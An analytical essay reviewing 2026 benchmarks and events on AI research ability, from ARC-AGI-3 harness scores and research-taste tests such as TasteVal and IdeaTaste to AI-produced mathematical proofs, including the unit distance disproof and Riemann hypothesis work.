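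Later scores depend heavily on the harness. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup uses features provided by the model's maker to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Model | Result reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models at launch | March | under 1% | – |
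| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The dispute over the two setups began in July with OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels in an adapted setup that kept its reasoning and condensed its context. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a common setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison between models fair. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. On 18 November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score, achieved in the adapted setup.

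GPT-6 Astra's results show that much of the difference comes from memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning level, including none. The model could evidently work out the games' rules, but it lost too much of what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes. A low score on a test of forming explanations can therefore result from the same state loss that ruins long engineering tasks.

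In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than people on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is with the median among those who completed each level, out of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize tested. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people, even after they could solve the games. The model wrote compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted. In another setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to navigate one maze game, added rules for combat and for guards that move, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is an example of the guessing, deducing and testing that Zahavy's critics say models can do.

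On Zahavy's account of discovery, such games would still leave out part of the jump. The designer of each game fixes its rules, so a player who works them out recovers an existing structure instead of proposing new basic assumptions. The tester also places the model in the game, so the model never has to decide that something is worth explaining. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have predictable mechanics and definite goals and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, ARC-AGI-4, is planned for early 2027 and will focus on tasks that require new ideas.

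GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but didn't make a single exact prediction in UltraDiscovery. Both tests require exploration without instructions, but completing a level in ARC-AGI-3 confirms that the player has understood enough. An UltraDiscovery agent gets no sign of success, starts with a false theory that has worked perfectly, and must combine clues that can each be plausibly explained away on their own. Much real research has all three of these features. No experiment has varied them one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

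### Training a model on the past

The most direct way to test Zahavy's claim would be to see whether a model could arrive at general relativity without having read about it. Researchers would train the model only on text from before a chosen date, give it the observations and puzzles scientists had at the time, and ask for an explanation. For Zahavy's example, the date would fall just before Einstein had his idea about the falling man in 1907.

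The main difficulty is leakage, where knowledge from after the cutoff date still reaches the model. Telling a modern model to answer as if it were 1907 wouldn't work, because its training data includes many accounts of relativity. Training a new model from scratch on older text removes most of the problem, but a library may list a 1920 edition under its original date of 1895, and a scanned book may include a modern introduction. The example conversations that teach a model to answer questions can also carry later knowledge, because they usually come from living people or other models. Even the prompt can leak part of the answer. Asking what a man feels as he falls off a roof would give the model the situation to think about, and finding that situation was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

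Researchers can check for leakage by searching the training text for later terms and by quizzing the model on later events. On 100 four-option questions about events nobody could have foreseen, a model with no leakage should get about 25 right, and a score of 40 would be strong evidence of a leak. The quiz should also include later scientific results, because a model could score 25 on the other questions and still have seen later physics.

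Even without leakage, a failure would be hard to interpret, because it might show only that the model had learned too little. Far less text survives from before 1907 than today's models learn from, so the model would probably be weaker in every way. In *The Industrialization of Research*, Jeannot (2026) attributes much of language models' promise for science to their broad training, which gives them connections between all disciplines at once. A model limited to old text would have fewer connections to draw on.

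A success could also overstate the model's ability. Suppose the model produces 10,000 proposals and a physicist picks out the one that resembles relativity. The physicist chose using knowledge from after the cutoff, and choosing well among 10,000 candidates may be most of the discovery. A fairer test would make the model rank its own proposals or limit it to a few, and would set the standard for success before anyone read them.

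Planck's work shows why that standard matters. In 1877, Ludwig Boltzmann divided energy into equal units to make a calculation easier, and his paper would be in the training text of a model with a cutoff in October 1900. If that model were given the formula Planck had by then and proposed fixed units of energy to explain it, the proposal would look like a jump. The judges would have to decide whether the model had borrowed Boltzmann's device or had proposed, as physicists later did, that energy really comes in fixed units.

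Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by asking current models about discoveries made after their training ended. This tests the models with their full abilities, although choosing the question still reveals that there is something to find. Invented worlds also avoid leakage, since no model can have read about a law that didn't exist, but this protection lasts only until the law is published. Li and colleagues published UltraDiscovery's hidden law in full after taking their measurements, so future models may have the answer in their training text.

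## Tests of research taste: choosing questions and designing experiments

Few of the agents in UltraDiscovery ran the experiments they needed. That is a failure of research taste, which *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

A team with a slow search page needs all of these abilities. It must decide whether speed is worth working on, since users may be leaving because the results are poor. It must design a comparison that can tell a slow database from a slow network. And when the average response time drops from 410 to 395 milliseconds, it must judge whether the change helped or traffic was lighter that afternoon. Tests from 2026 suggest that current models are much better at designing comparisons than at choosing problems.

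### Eight tasks and a fixed coder

Most tests of AI research measure judgement and programming together, so a model with good ideas scores badly if its code fails. TasteVal separates the two. The model being tested, called the Researcher, describes experiments in words and reads reports on them. A second agent, the Coder, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports what happened without drawing conclusions. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8 and isn't told whether its instructions come from a person or a model. A monitoring model rejects descriptions that are too vague to carry out, so the Coder can't fill the gaps with its own judgement.

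The eight tasks come from AI development, and Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that future models can't learn the answers. They published one other task, which isn't part of the test. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million of them to train a small model. The score is the trained model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher has to find out whether that is better than giving Zulu a smaller share.

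Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and the same limits, but without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each task was the standard for judging 20 models, which made six attempts per task.

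### Taste as saved compute

If the expert's best score on a task took all 40 hours of computing and a model reaches the same score after 20, the model's compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a model needs all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers with a geometric mean, as METR does with the times people take.

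They also compare final scores, regardless of how much computing each run used. The scores are scaled so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert gets 1.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
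| Best human expert per task | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 (0.39 to 0.98) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.55) |

A multiplier of 2.30 means that Opus 5.5 typically needed about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The interval runs from 9 to 35 hours, so the advantage could be large or slight. The intervals for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra include a multiplier of 1, so those models may be no better than the experts. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of tasks, because a model's multiplier varies greatly between tasks.

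The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (interval 1.7 to 5.0). Final scores have doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break in the trend. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold, while the final score rose by a factor of 1.6.

Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose that late in a task each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score. A researcher 2.3 times as efficient as the expert has the equivalent of 92 hours instead of 40, or 1.2 doublings, and would finish at about 1.12, close to Opus 5.5's actual score. The saved hours are valuable to a laboratory short of processors, but the final score is better evidence about originality, and it doesn't suggest that models have suddenly begun to find solutions that experts miss.

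The tasks also suit agents because each has a fast, reliable score. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions in which the Researcher didn't know how the scoring worked and couldn't see any scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried these versions, so they might have done worse too. Agents do cost less than experts. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123, about 32 times as much.

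### Deciding what a result means

Jaffe and Sherburn found that the models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. Training the same design twice gives slightly different scores, because training involves random choices. The strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. If identical runs differ by 0.02 and a new mix of training text improves the score by 0.01, the gain may be luck. An agent that accepts it may build its next experiments on a change that does nothing.

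The experts also worked in smaller steps. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, typically with one change in each, and cancelled about five of them. Fable 5.1 proposed about 24, often with several training runs in each, and seldom stopped an experiment unless it found a bug. It still did about as well as the experts overall, so it probably made up for these habits by choosing good ideas to test.

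A different harness might improve these habits. Jaffe and Sherburn tried one that made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while each experiment ran, for up to 200,000 tokens. The model began to write down numerical predictions in advance, and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes 1, which would mean no improvement.

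### New combinations of known parts

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality. The four categories were tuning an existing recipe, combining published components, changing the structure of a component, and using a component that nobody had published. None of the 540 solutions fell in the last category, and neither did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs.

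The experts did not invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a known component. Perhaps trying to invent something isn't worthwhile when a researcher has 40 hours on one processor. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another set of AI research tasks. Only three of 252 agent solutions counted as novel after human review, and even those used familiar components in an unexpected way. We can't use such tasks to show that agents are less inventive than people unless the people who attempt them invent something.

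TasteVal also gives every participant the problem to solve, so it doesn't test what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls a "nose" for promising directions. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the share of simulations in which better taste alone keeps speeding up AI research rose from 51% to 88%. This calculation assumes that models are improving as fast at choosing problems as they are at experiments, but evidence from political science suggests they aren't.

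### A political scientist as the standard

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes a test called SnyderBench, in which 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. As examples of good taste, the models received summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former adviser.

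Doctoral students and AI graders then compared the models' proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly, and which proposal would teach us more about an important question, assuming nobody yet knew the answer.

GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the policy's effect from the states' other differences. Newer models propose using natural experiments, where chance or an arbitrary rule decides who is affected. For example, if towns above a certain population must use a different voting system, a researcher can compare towns just above the line with towns just below it. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design. GPT-6.2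 Astra won 93% of its comparisons, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews.

The graders mostly preferred Snyder's choice of question. Only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly better, according to 杨. No OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons.

The design result probably overstates the models' ability somewhat. Some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since adopted stricter methods for establishing causes. Hall and Myers also compared proposals, so a winning design might depend on records that don't exist.

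The result on questions has a different weakness. The human graders didn't consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether questions in such a field have any objective quality for a model to aim at. They also suggest that people may value a question because a person came up with it, but this can't directly explain the choices of graders who didn't know where the questions came from.

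Disagreement among the graders makes the scores hard to interpret. If graders decided half the comparisons by tossing a coin, a model whose questions were always better would win only 75% of the time. But coin tosses would pull every score towards 50%, not leave most models consistently below it. On average, the graders must have preferred something about Snyder's questions, even if it was only that the questions sounded more like political science.

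Researchers can agree more often when they discuss the proposals they are judging. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. They then kept 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident, and estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing. Dropping the pairs that divided the researchers may also have removed the most original proposals.

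### Comparing proposals with later papers

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged AI agents' research proposals against the papers that people in the same fields published between January and August 2026. The agents, built on six models, searched the literature available at the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The study covered four fields: machine learning systems, code generation, world models and automated research.

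A language model first reduces every paper and proposal to five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, software finds the five most similar proposals, and a judge model decides for each part whether any of them matches the paper. Rare matches count for more. The weight of a part is −log₂(p), where p is the share of human papers that match another human paper on that part. The weight is 1 if half of the papers do and 4 if one in sixteen do.

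Zhong and colleagues set the human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. Even these overlapped little. In machine learning systems, the average paper had matches for only 13.6% of its weighted parts. The agents reached about 18% of the human level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. They often arrived at the same problems and motivations as people, but much less often at the same approaches and plans. Groups of agents up to 17 times larger also fell far short of the human level.

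### Taste or conformity

A high score on IdeaTaste means that agents propose what people were about to do anyway. If the same test had been run on theories of gravity in 1907, with the next eight months of physics papers as the standard, Einstein's idea that a falling man would not feel his own weight would have scored close to zero, while a proposal to search again for the hypothetical planet Vulcan might have scored well. What people publish also depends on their funding, their equipment and what reviewers will accept. And someone who published in August 2026 could have read papers from that spring, which the agents could not.

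One result casts doubt on whether the score tracks ability. In machine learning systems, when agents could read one another's proposals, Llama 4 Scout, a model from April 2025, scored 5.95% on matching ideas. The newer Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each scored about 2.3%. It would be surprising if Llama had more than twice their taste. Its proposals may have been more conventional, or vague enough to match more papers.

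Zhong and colleagues tested the charge of conformity by asking experts to rate proposals and papers without knowing which came from AI. The AI proposals scored furthest below the human papers on expected success, and the proposals that matched no human paper scored worst. This is good evidence that the typical unmatched proposal is weak rather than ahead of its time. The ratings are less useful for finding an exception, because experts estimate an idea's chances from what has worked in their field before, and because one brilliant proposal among thousands would barely change the average.

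Using citations as the standard has the same problem. *TastyBench* (December 2025) tested whether models could predict how quickly papers would collect citations. Citation speed favours methods that many researchers can use immediately, and an idea that takes ten years to catch on would score badly.

### Scientists rate ideas about their own puzzles

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that experts lean towards the familiar. The researchers gave 26 language models puzzles from 121,640 recent papers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, without the papers' own hypotheses, and asked for new ones. They then invited the papers' authors to rate the results, and 6,749 scientists took part, producing 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

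The scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. A hypothesis's likelihood of being true influenced their willingness more than twice as much as its novelty did. This caution is sensible when a failed experiment wastes a year, but a model trained to win experts' approval will learn some of it.

Models can learn at least part of scientists' current research taste. Bao and colleagues trained a small model on the ratings, and in 69% of pairs of biology hypotheses it picked the one that the scientist found more novel. Independent conference reviewers agree on about 61% of comparisons between papers, although that is a different task. But fields revise their standards, and a model trained on today's ratings would need retraining when they do.

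The study also found that models without written reasoning tended to produce similar hypotheses for the same puzzle, while the seven reasoning models produced hypotheses as varied as the human ones. Most agents now use reasoning models, so the objection that AI ideas are too similar is weaker than it was, at least for ideas about a puzzle that someone else has chosen.

Every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent, far less often than the scientists, who had done so in 0.8% of their papers. In 90.6% of the cases where the scientists had proposed one, no model did. A null hypothesis such as "the new index will not make searches faster" is useful if it saves a team a month of work. One likely cause of the gap is that journals publish few null results, so few appear in the models' training data. The scientists also knew of failed experiments and early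 results that were not in the prompt, which gave them an advantage.

Models also judged hypotheses leniently. DeepSeek R1 rated the novelty of the models' hypotheses at 7.30 out of 9 on average, and that of the scientists' at 6.20. No AI judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' ratings. An agent that generates ideas and then uses such a judge to select among them could easily approve its own weak ideas.

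The models that Bao and colleagues name, such as DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and nobody has repeated the survey with models from late 2026. The scientists also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have made them less willing to pursue them. Senior scientists in particular were less willing, although they didn't rate the hypotheses as any worse.

### Twelve weeks with 936 agents

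Each of these tests isolates one part of research. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint of 19 November 2026 by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors, followed agents through whole studies. Maier (2026) describes the design in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents worked in 35 laboratories, each with human operators. The operators provided the hardware, set the budgets and chose the research topics, but were not allowed to write code, debug or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models.

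The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and founded a journal. Most of their experiments trained or examined open models with at most 14 billion weights, so that others could check every result by running the code. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all.

Raters then compared the agents' studies with recent human preprints without knowing which were which. They scored the agents' studies higher on rigour and on keeping claims in proportion to the evidence, but lower on novelty and significance (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*).

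These agents were willing to correct mistakes, whereas Fable 5.1 seldom checked whether a gain was real in TasteVal. The setting may explain the difference, since these agents could expect others to rerun their code, and a shared record linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files behind them. If so, teams could improve how agents interpret results by making them check one another's work, without waiting for better models.

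The low scores for novelty and significance are harder to interpret. Human operators had already chosen the topics, which should have made it easier for the agents to work on something important. But experiments on small open models can produce only certain kinds of discovery, while the people who wrote the human preprints could choose any topic and any equipment they could afford. Giving human researchers the same topics, budgets and hardware would show how much of the gap is due to the agents.

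## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about new ideas

New ideas are easier to judge in mathematics than in that study's experiments on small models. A proof needs no special equipment, and mathematicians had agreed that many open problems were important long before AI solved any of them. The proofs of 2026 are therefore the largest body of evidence on whether language models can have new ideas.

### The unit distance problem

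In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart in a set of n points on a flat sheet. With four points the answer is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large n, the best known arrangement was a square grid at a carefully chosen scale.

In a large square grid with a spacing of 1, two points are √1105 apart if the squares of their horizontal and vertical distances add up to 1,105. The pairs of distances that work are 33 and 4, 32 and 9, 31 and 12, and 24 and 23. Each pair gives eight moves, because we can swap the two distances and reverse either direction, so every point far from the edge has 32 others at that distance. If we shrink the grid until √1105 becomes one unit, nearly every point has 32 neighbours at unit distance.

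The number 1,105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Each further prime of this kind doubles the number of neighbours. But the next one, 29, requires about 29 times as many points, and the one after it, 37, requires about 37 times as many again. The number of pairs therefore grows as

n^(1 + C/log log n),

where C is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could beat this kind of growth. According to Lean's *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a page from the project behind a widely used proof checker, most mathematicians believed him. One reason was a 2025 proof that, for typical other ways of measuring distance, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n.

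In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a positive number that stays the same as n grows.

### Old tools and a bet against Erdős

Mathematicians can treat each grid point as a complex number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Erdős stayed within this one number system and looked for better and better scales. The model's construction moves to a richer number system at every step and keeps the scale fixed within each one, according to the technology site Live in the Future. The richer systems contain more pairs of numbers exactly one unit apart.

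A rough count shows why this helps. The degree d of a number system is how many ordinary fractions it takes to write down one of its members, which is two for a + bi. Suppose a system of degree d gives each point A^d neighbours and needs B^d points. With n = B^d points, each point has

A^d = n^(log A / log B)

neighbours, which is a fixed power of n. Finding an endless supply of such systems takes class field theory, an advanced part of algebraic number theory.

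Will Sawin, a number theorist at Princeton, soon improved the result to δ = 0.014, according to the Mathematical Association of America. The Decoder explains that each time the number of points doubles, this gives about 1% more pairs than the expected doubling. The full answer remains open, because the best known upper limit, from 1984, is n^(4/3). If we ignore constant factors, an exponent of 1.014 overtakes Erdős's grid only when n has more than 10²¹ digits, so nobody could have noticed the improvement by drawing points or trying arrangements on a computer.

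Live in the Future reports the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list of what a person would have needed to find the disproof first. They would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture instead of proving it, think of extending Erdős's construction to general number systems, and know enough class field theory to finish. Models easily meet the first and last conditions, which require patience and knowledge. The second required a willingness to ignore what most experts believed. Only the third was a new mathematical idea, and although it generalised an existing construction, it was still a good one. Sawin wrote that no human had found it obvious why the switch works, and Noga Alon, a leading expert on such problems, called the use of number theory elegant and clever.

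### Many attempts and a missing "nose"

In early August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. A few days later, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that almost all of the most famous AI results were counterexamples, meaning objects that refute a general claim. The unit distance result was one of them.

Gowers doubted that models are especially good at finding counterexamples. One reason is that the category is hard to define. Ivan Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes can be restated as the existence of a number beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody would call that number an example. Mathematicians also look for examples inside most proofs. To show that every object with property P has property Q, for instance, they often search for a third property that follows from P and implies Q.

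His alternative explanation is that models know a great deal of mathematics and can keep trying after a huge number of failed attempts. If so, they would do best on problems that can be solved by trying many ideas, not necessarily original ones, until one works. Experts' reactions gave this some support, because experts were often amazed that a model had solved a problem, then realised that a suitable specialist could have found the approach with one small hint.

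Some ways of finding an example suit this style, such as testing a stock of standard examples, or choosing an object at random and proving that it probably works. Others need more judgement. For example, a mathematician may start with an almost unspecified object, try to prove that it has the required property, and add a detail each time the proof needs one. This takes a "nose" for whether they are making progress, which Gowers thought ChatGPT 5.6 Pro did not quite have. When he discussed open problems with the model, he often got the reply that his question had been reduced to a narrower one. These replies sounded promising at first, but no longer did after five of them had led to no obvious progress.

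A faster search can't always make up for poor judgement about which options to try. If each step offers ten options, searching a thousand times faster lets you look only three steps deeper. A mathematician who narrows the ten options to two has about 4,000 routes to check over twelve steps.

Gowers attributes the weakness partly to the text models are trained on. A mathematician may spend two years on failed approaches and then publish ten pages that go straight to the answer, so a model trained on those pages learns nothing about when to give up. People don't learn much about this from published proofs either, but they learn it by doing research. Models can also practise on problems with checkable answers, and Gowers suggests penalising them for exploring too many dead ends. He thought models might overcome the weakness within a year or two.

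### A proof as surprising as the cap-set solution

Gowers said he would be convinced that this has happened by an AI proof that surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. The problem generalises the card game Set, in which each card has four features with three possible values each, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different in every feature. At most 20 of the 81 cards can be on the table without such a trio among them. The cap-set problem is to find how this maximum grows with the number of features, n.

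For decades, the best upper limits were only slightly below 3ⁿ, the total number of cards. The 2016 proof lowered the limit to about 2.76ⁿ with a short argument using polynomials. Gowers recalls that it far surpassed the earlier limits, used a method unlike anything he had considered, and quickly led many people to explore what else the method could do. He also expects a proof of this kind to seem natural in hindsight but be hard to stumble on.

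The test is hard to pass, and the result depends partly on what other people do after the proof appears. It also doesn't show how the model found the idea. Gowers points out that an argument may look like deep thought but have a close precedent in the literature. He suggests experiments on weaker models trained on less mathematics, but these may fail simply because they are weaker. Models trained only on old physics have the same problem.

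### Hundreds of results in one day

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. By OpenAI's count, the papers fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Lean certificates, which let a computer check every step, covered 42% of the results. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Aaronson (2026) pointed out in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction by 20 November.

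Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) made a broader count, covering the 300 open problems that papers mention most often. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The pattern that Gowers noticed in August had therefore disappeared by the end of the year, which supports his doubt that models are especially good at finding counterexamples.

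djbinder also found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems had been resolved in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. This shows how quickly models now solve problems that people care about, but mentions measure a problem's fame and not how original its solution has to be.

The October figures are also relevant to Gowers's idea of many attempts. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens on average. If one attempt used 20,000 tokens, 20 million would allow 1,000 attempts, enough for a blind search of only three steps with ten options each. Unless the solutions were very close to known results, the model must have discarded most bad approaches early, which takes at least some of the nose for good approaches that Gowers found missing. But it failed on about nine problems in ten, so much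 of OpenAI's success may have come from trying many problems instead of making many attempts at each. Outsiders can't examine the search in detail, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the attempts for only ten results.

### Old ideas in new places

The most celebrated October result was a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a number x. The full hypothesis implies that the formula is never wrong by much more than √x. The October proof limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, that limit is 10¹⁴, compared with 10⁸ under the full hypothesis. But nobody had previously proved any limit of the form x^c with c below 1, and most consequences of the full hypothesis follow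 from this weaker version.

The AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis required no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The number theorist Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof partly used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." Leech and colleagues report that the paper presenting the proof describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

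In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer also reports finding a favourite trick from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. The trick replaces a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He called both solutions "deeply creative".

These cases count against the view that models can only repeat the arguments in their training data. They also fit the results of TasteVal, where no model used a component that was new to the literature. Combining known ideas was enough to solve mathematical problems that experts had expected to need new ones. If experts can be wrong about which problems need a new concept, we should be cautious when someone claims that a scientific theory needs one. Gasarch (2026), joking in *AI, Math, the document-drop.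 Non-Tech Thoughts*, implied that most mathematicians also combine known ideas and write them up badly.

### The Unique Games proof

One October result seems to contain a more original idea. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns problems whose best answer takes too long to find, so people settle for a good one. One such problem is dividing the members of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A standard method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means no fast method can do it unless fast methods exist for thousands of other problems that seem intractable.

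Researchers in this field use codes that spread information over a long string, so that a few random checks can reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. On the night of the release, she wrote to her husband, Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively and unlike the codes that researchers normally use. Aaronson published her messages in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

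Moshkovitz is well qualified to recognise a new code, and the proof has a Lean certificate, so the code works as intended. But these were her first impressions of a paper she found impossible to read without AI help. She also thought a proof using a more natural code might exist. If someone finds one, the model's code may come to seem unnecessary.

A proof that known techniques can't solve a problem would be better evidence that a solution is new than an expert's first impression. Mathematicians have such proofs for particular techniques. Gasarch gives the example of relativizing techniques, which work just as well if a computer can consult an imaginary device that answers certain questions in a single step. These techniques cannot settle whether P equals NP, the central question about which problems have fast solutions, so any proof that settles it must use something else. Moshkovitz complained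 that the Unique Games paper relies on earlier work without discussing why this is possible despite existing impossibility results. Explaining how the proof gets around those results would show more precisely what is new in it.

### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and a generalised version. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his attempts to get a readable proof from Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages. He instead published four pages of explanation and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Several people independently ran the code through Lean that day. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann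 hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

The proof is also strong evidence about long tasks. An error rate of one in a million lines would have left about 17 errors, and one wrong step can ruin a proof. Lean makes work on this scale possible by rejecting invalid steps, so the model can repair them before building on them. The million-move Towers of Hanoi run depended on similar protection against errors, but the researchers supplied its strategy. Alpöge guided the search for this proof, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

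We can learn less about new ideas from this proof, because nobody understood its many steps when it appeared. On the same day, the president of the American Mathematical Society posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo of Stanford, containing a proposed proof of the generalised hypothesis made without AI. Another mathematician had been checking it for months, but specialists were still withholding judgement. If Masullo's argument is correct, people were close to solving the problem anyway, with a proof that others can read.

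Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Despite this resemblance, there are quick ways to calculate the determinant of a large table, and the conjecture says that no similarly quick method exists for the permanent. The two companies proved different lower limits on the number of steps, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains. For an n-by-n table, Anthropic's limit grows roughly as

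n^((log n)^(1/3))

and OpenAI's as n^((log n)^(1/4)), apart from constants in the exponents. Both eventually exceed every fixed power of n. Two laboratories reaching the same goal by arguments of different strength makes a single lucky run a less likely explanation.

### Has any proof passed Gowers's test?

Gowers belongs to the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI to release the October results. He doesn't appear to have said publicly whether any later proof passes his test.

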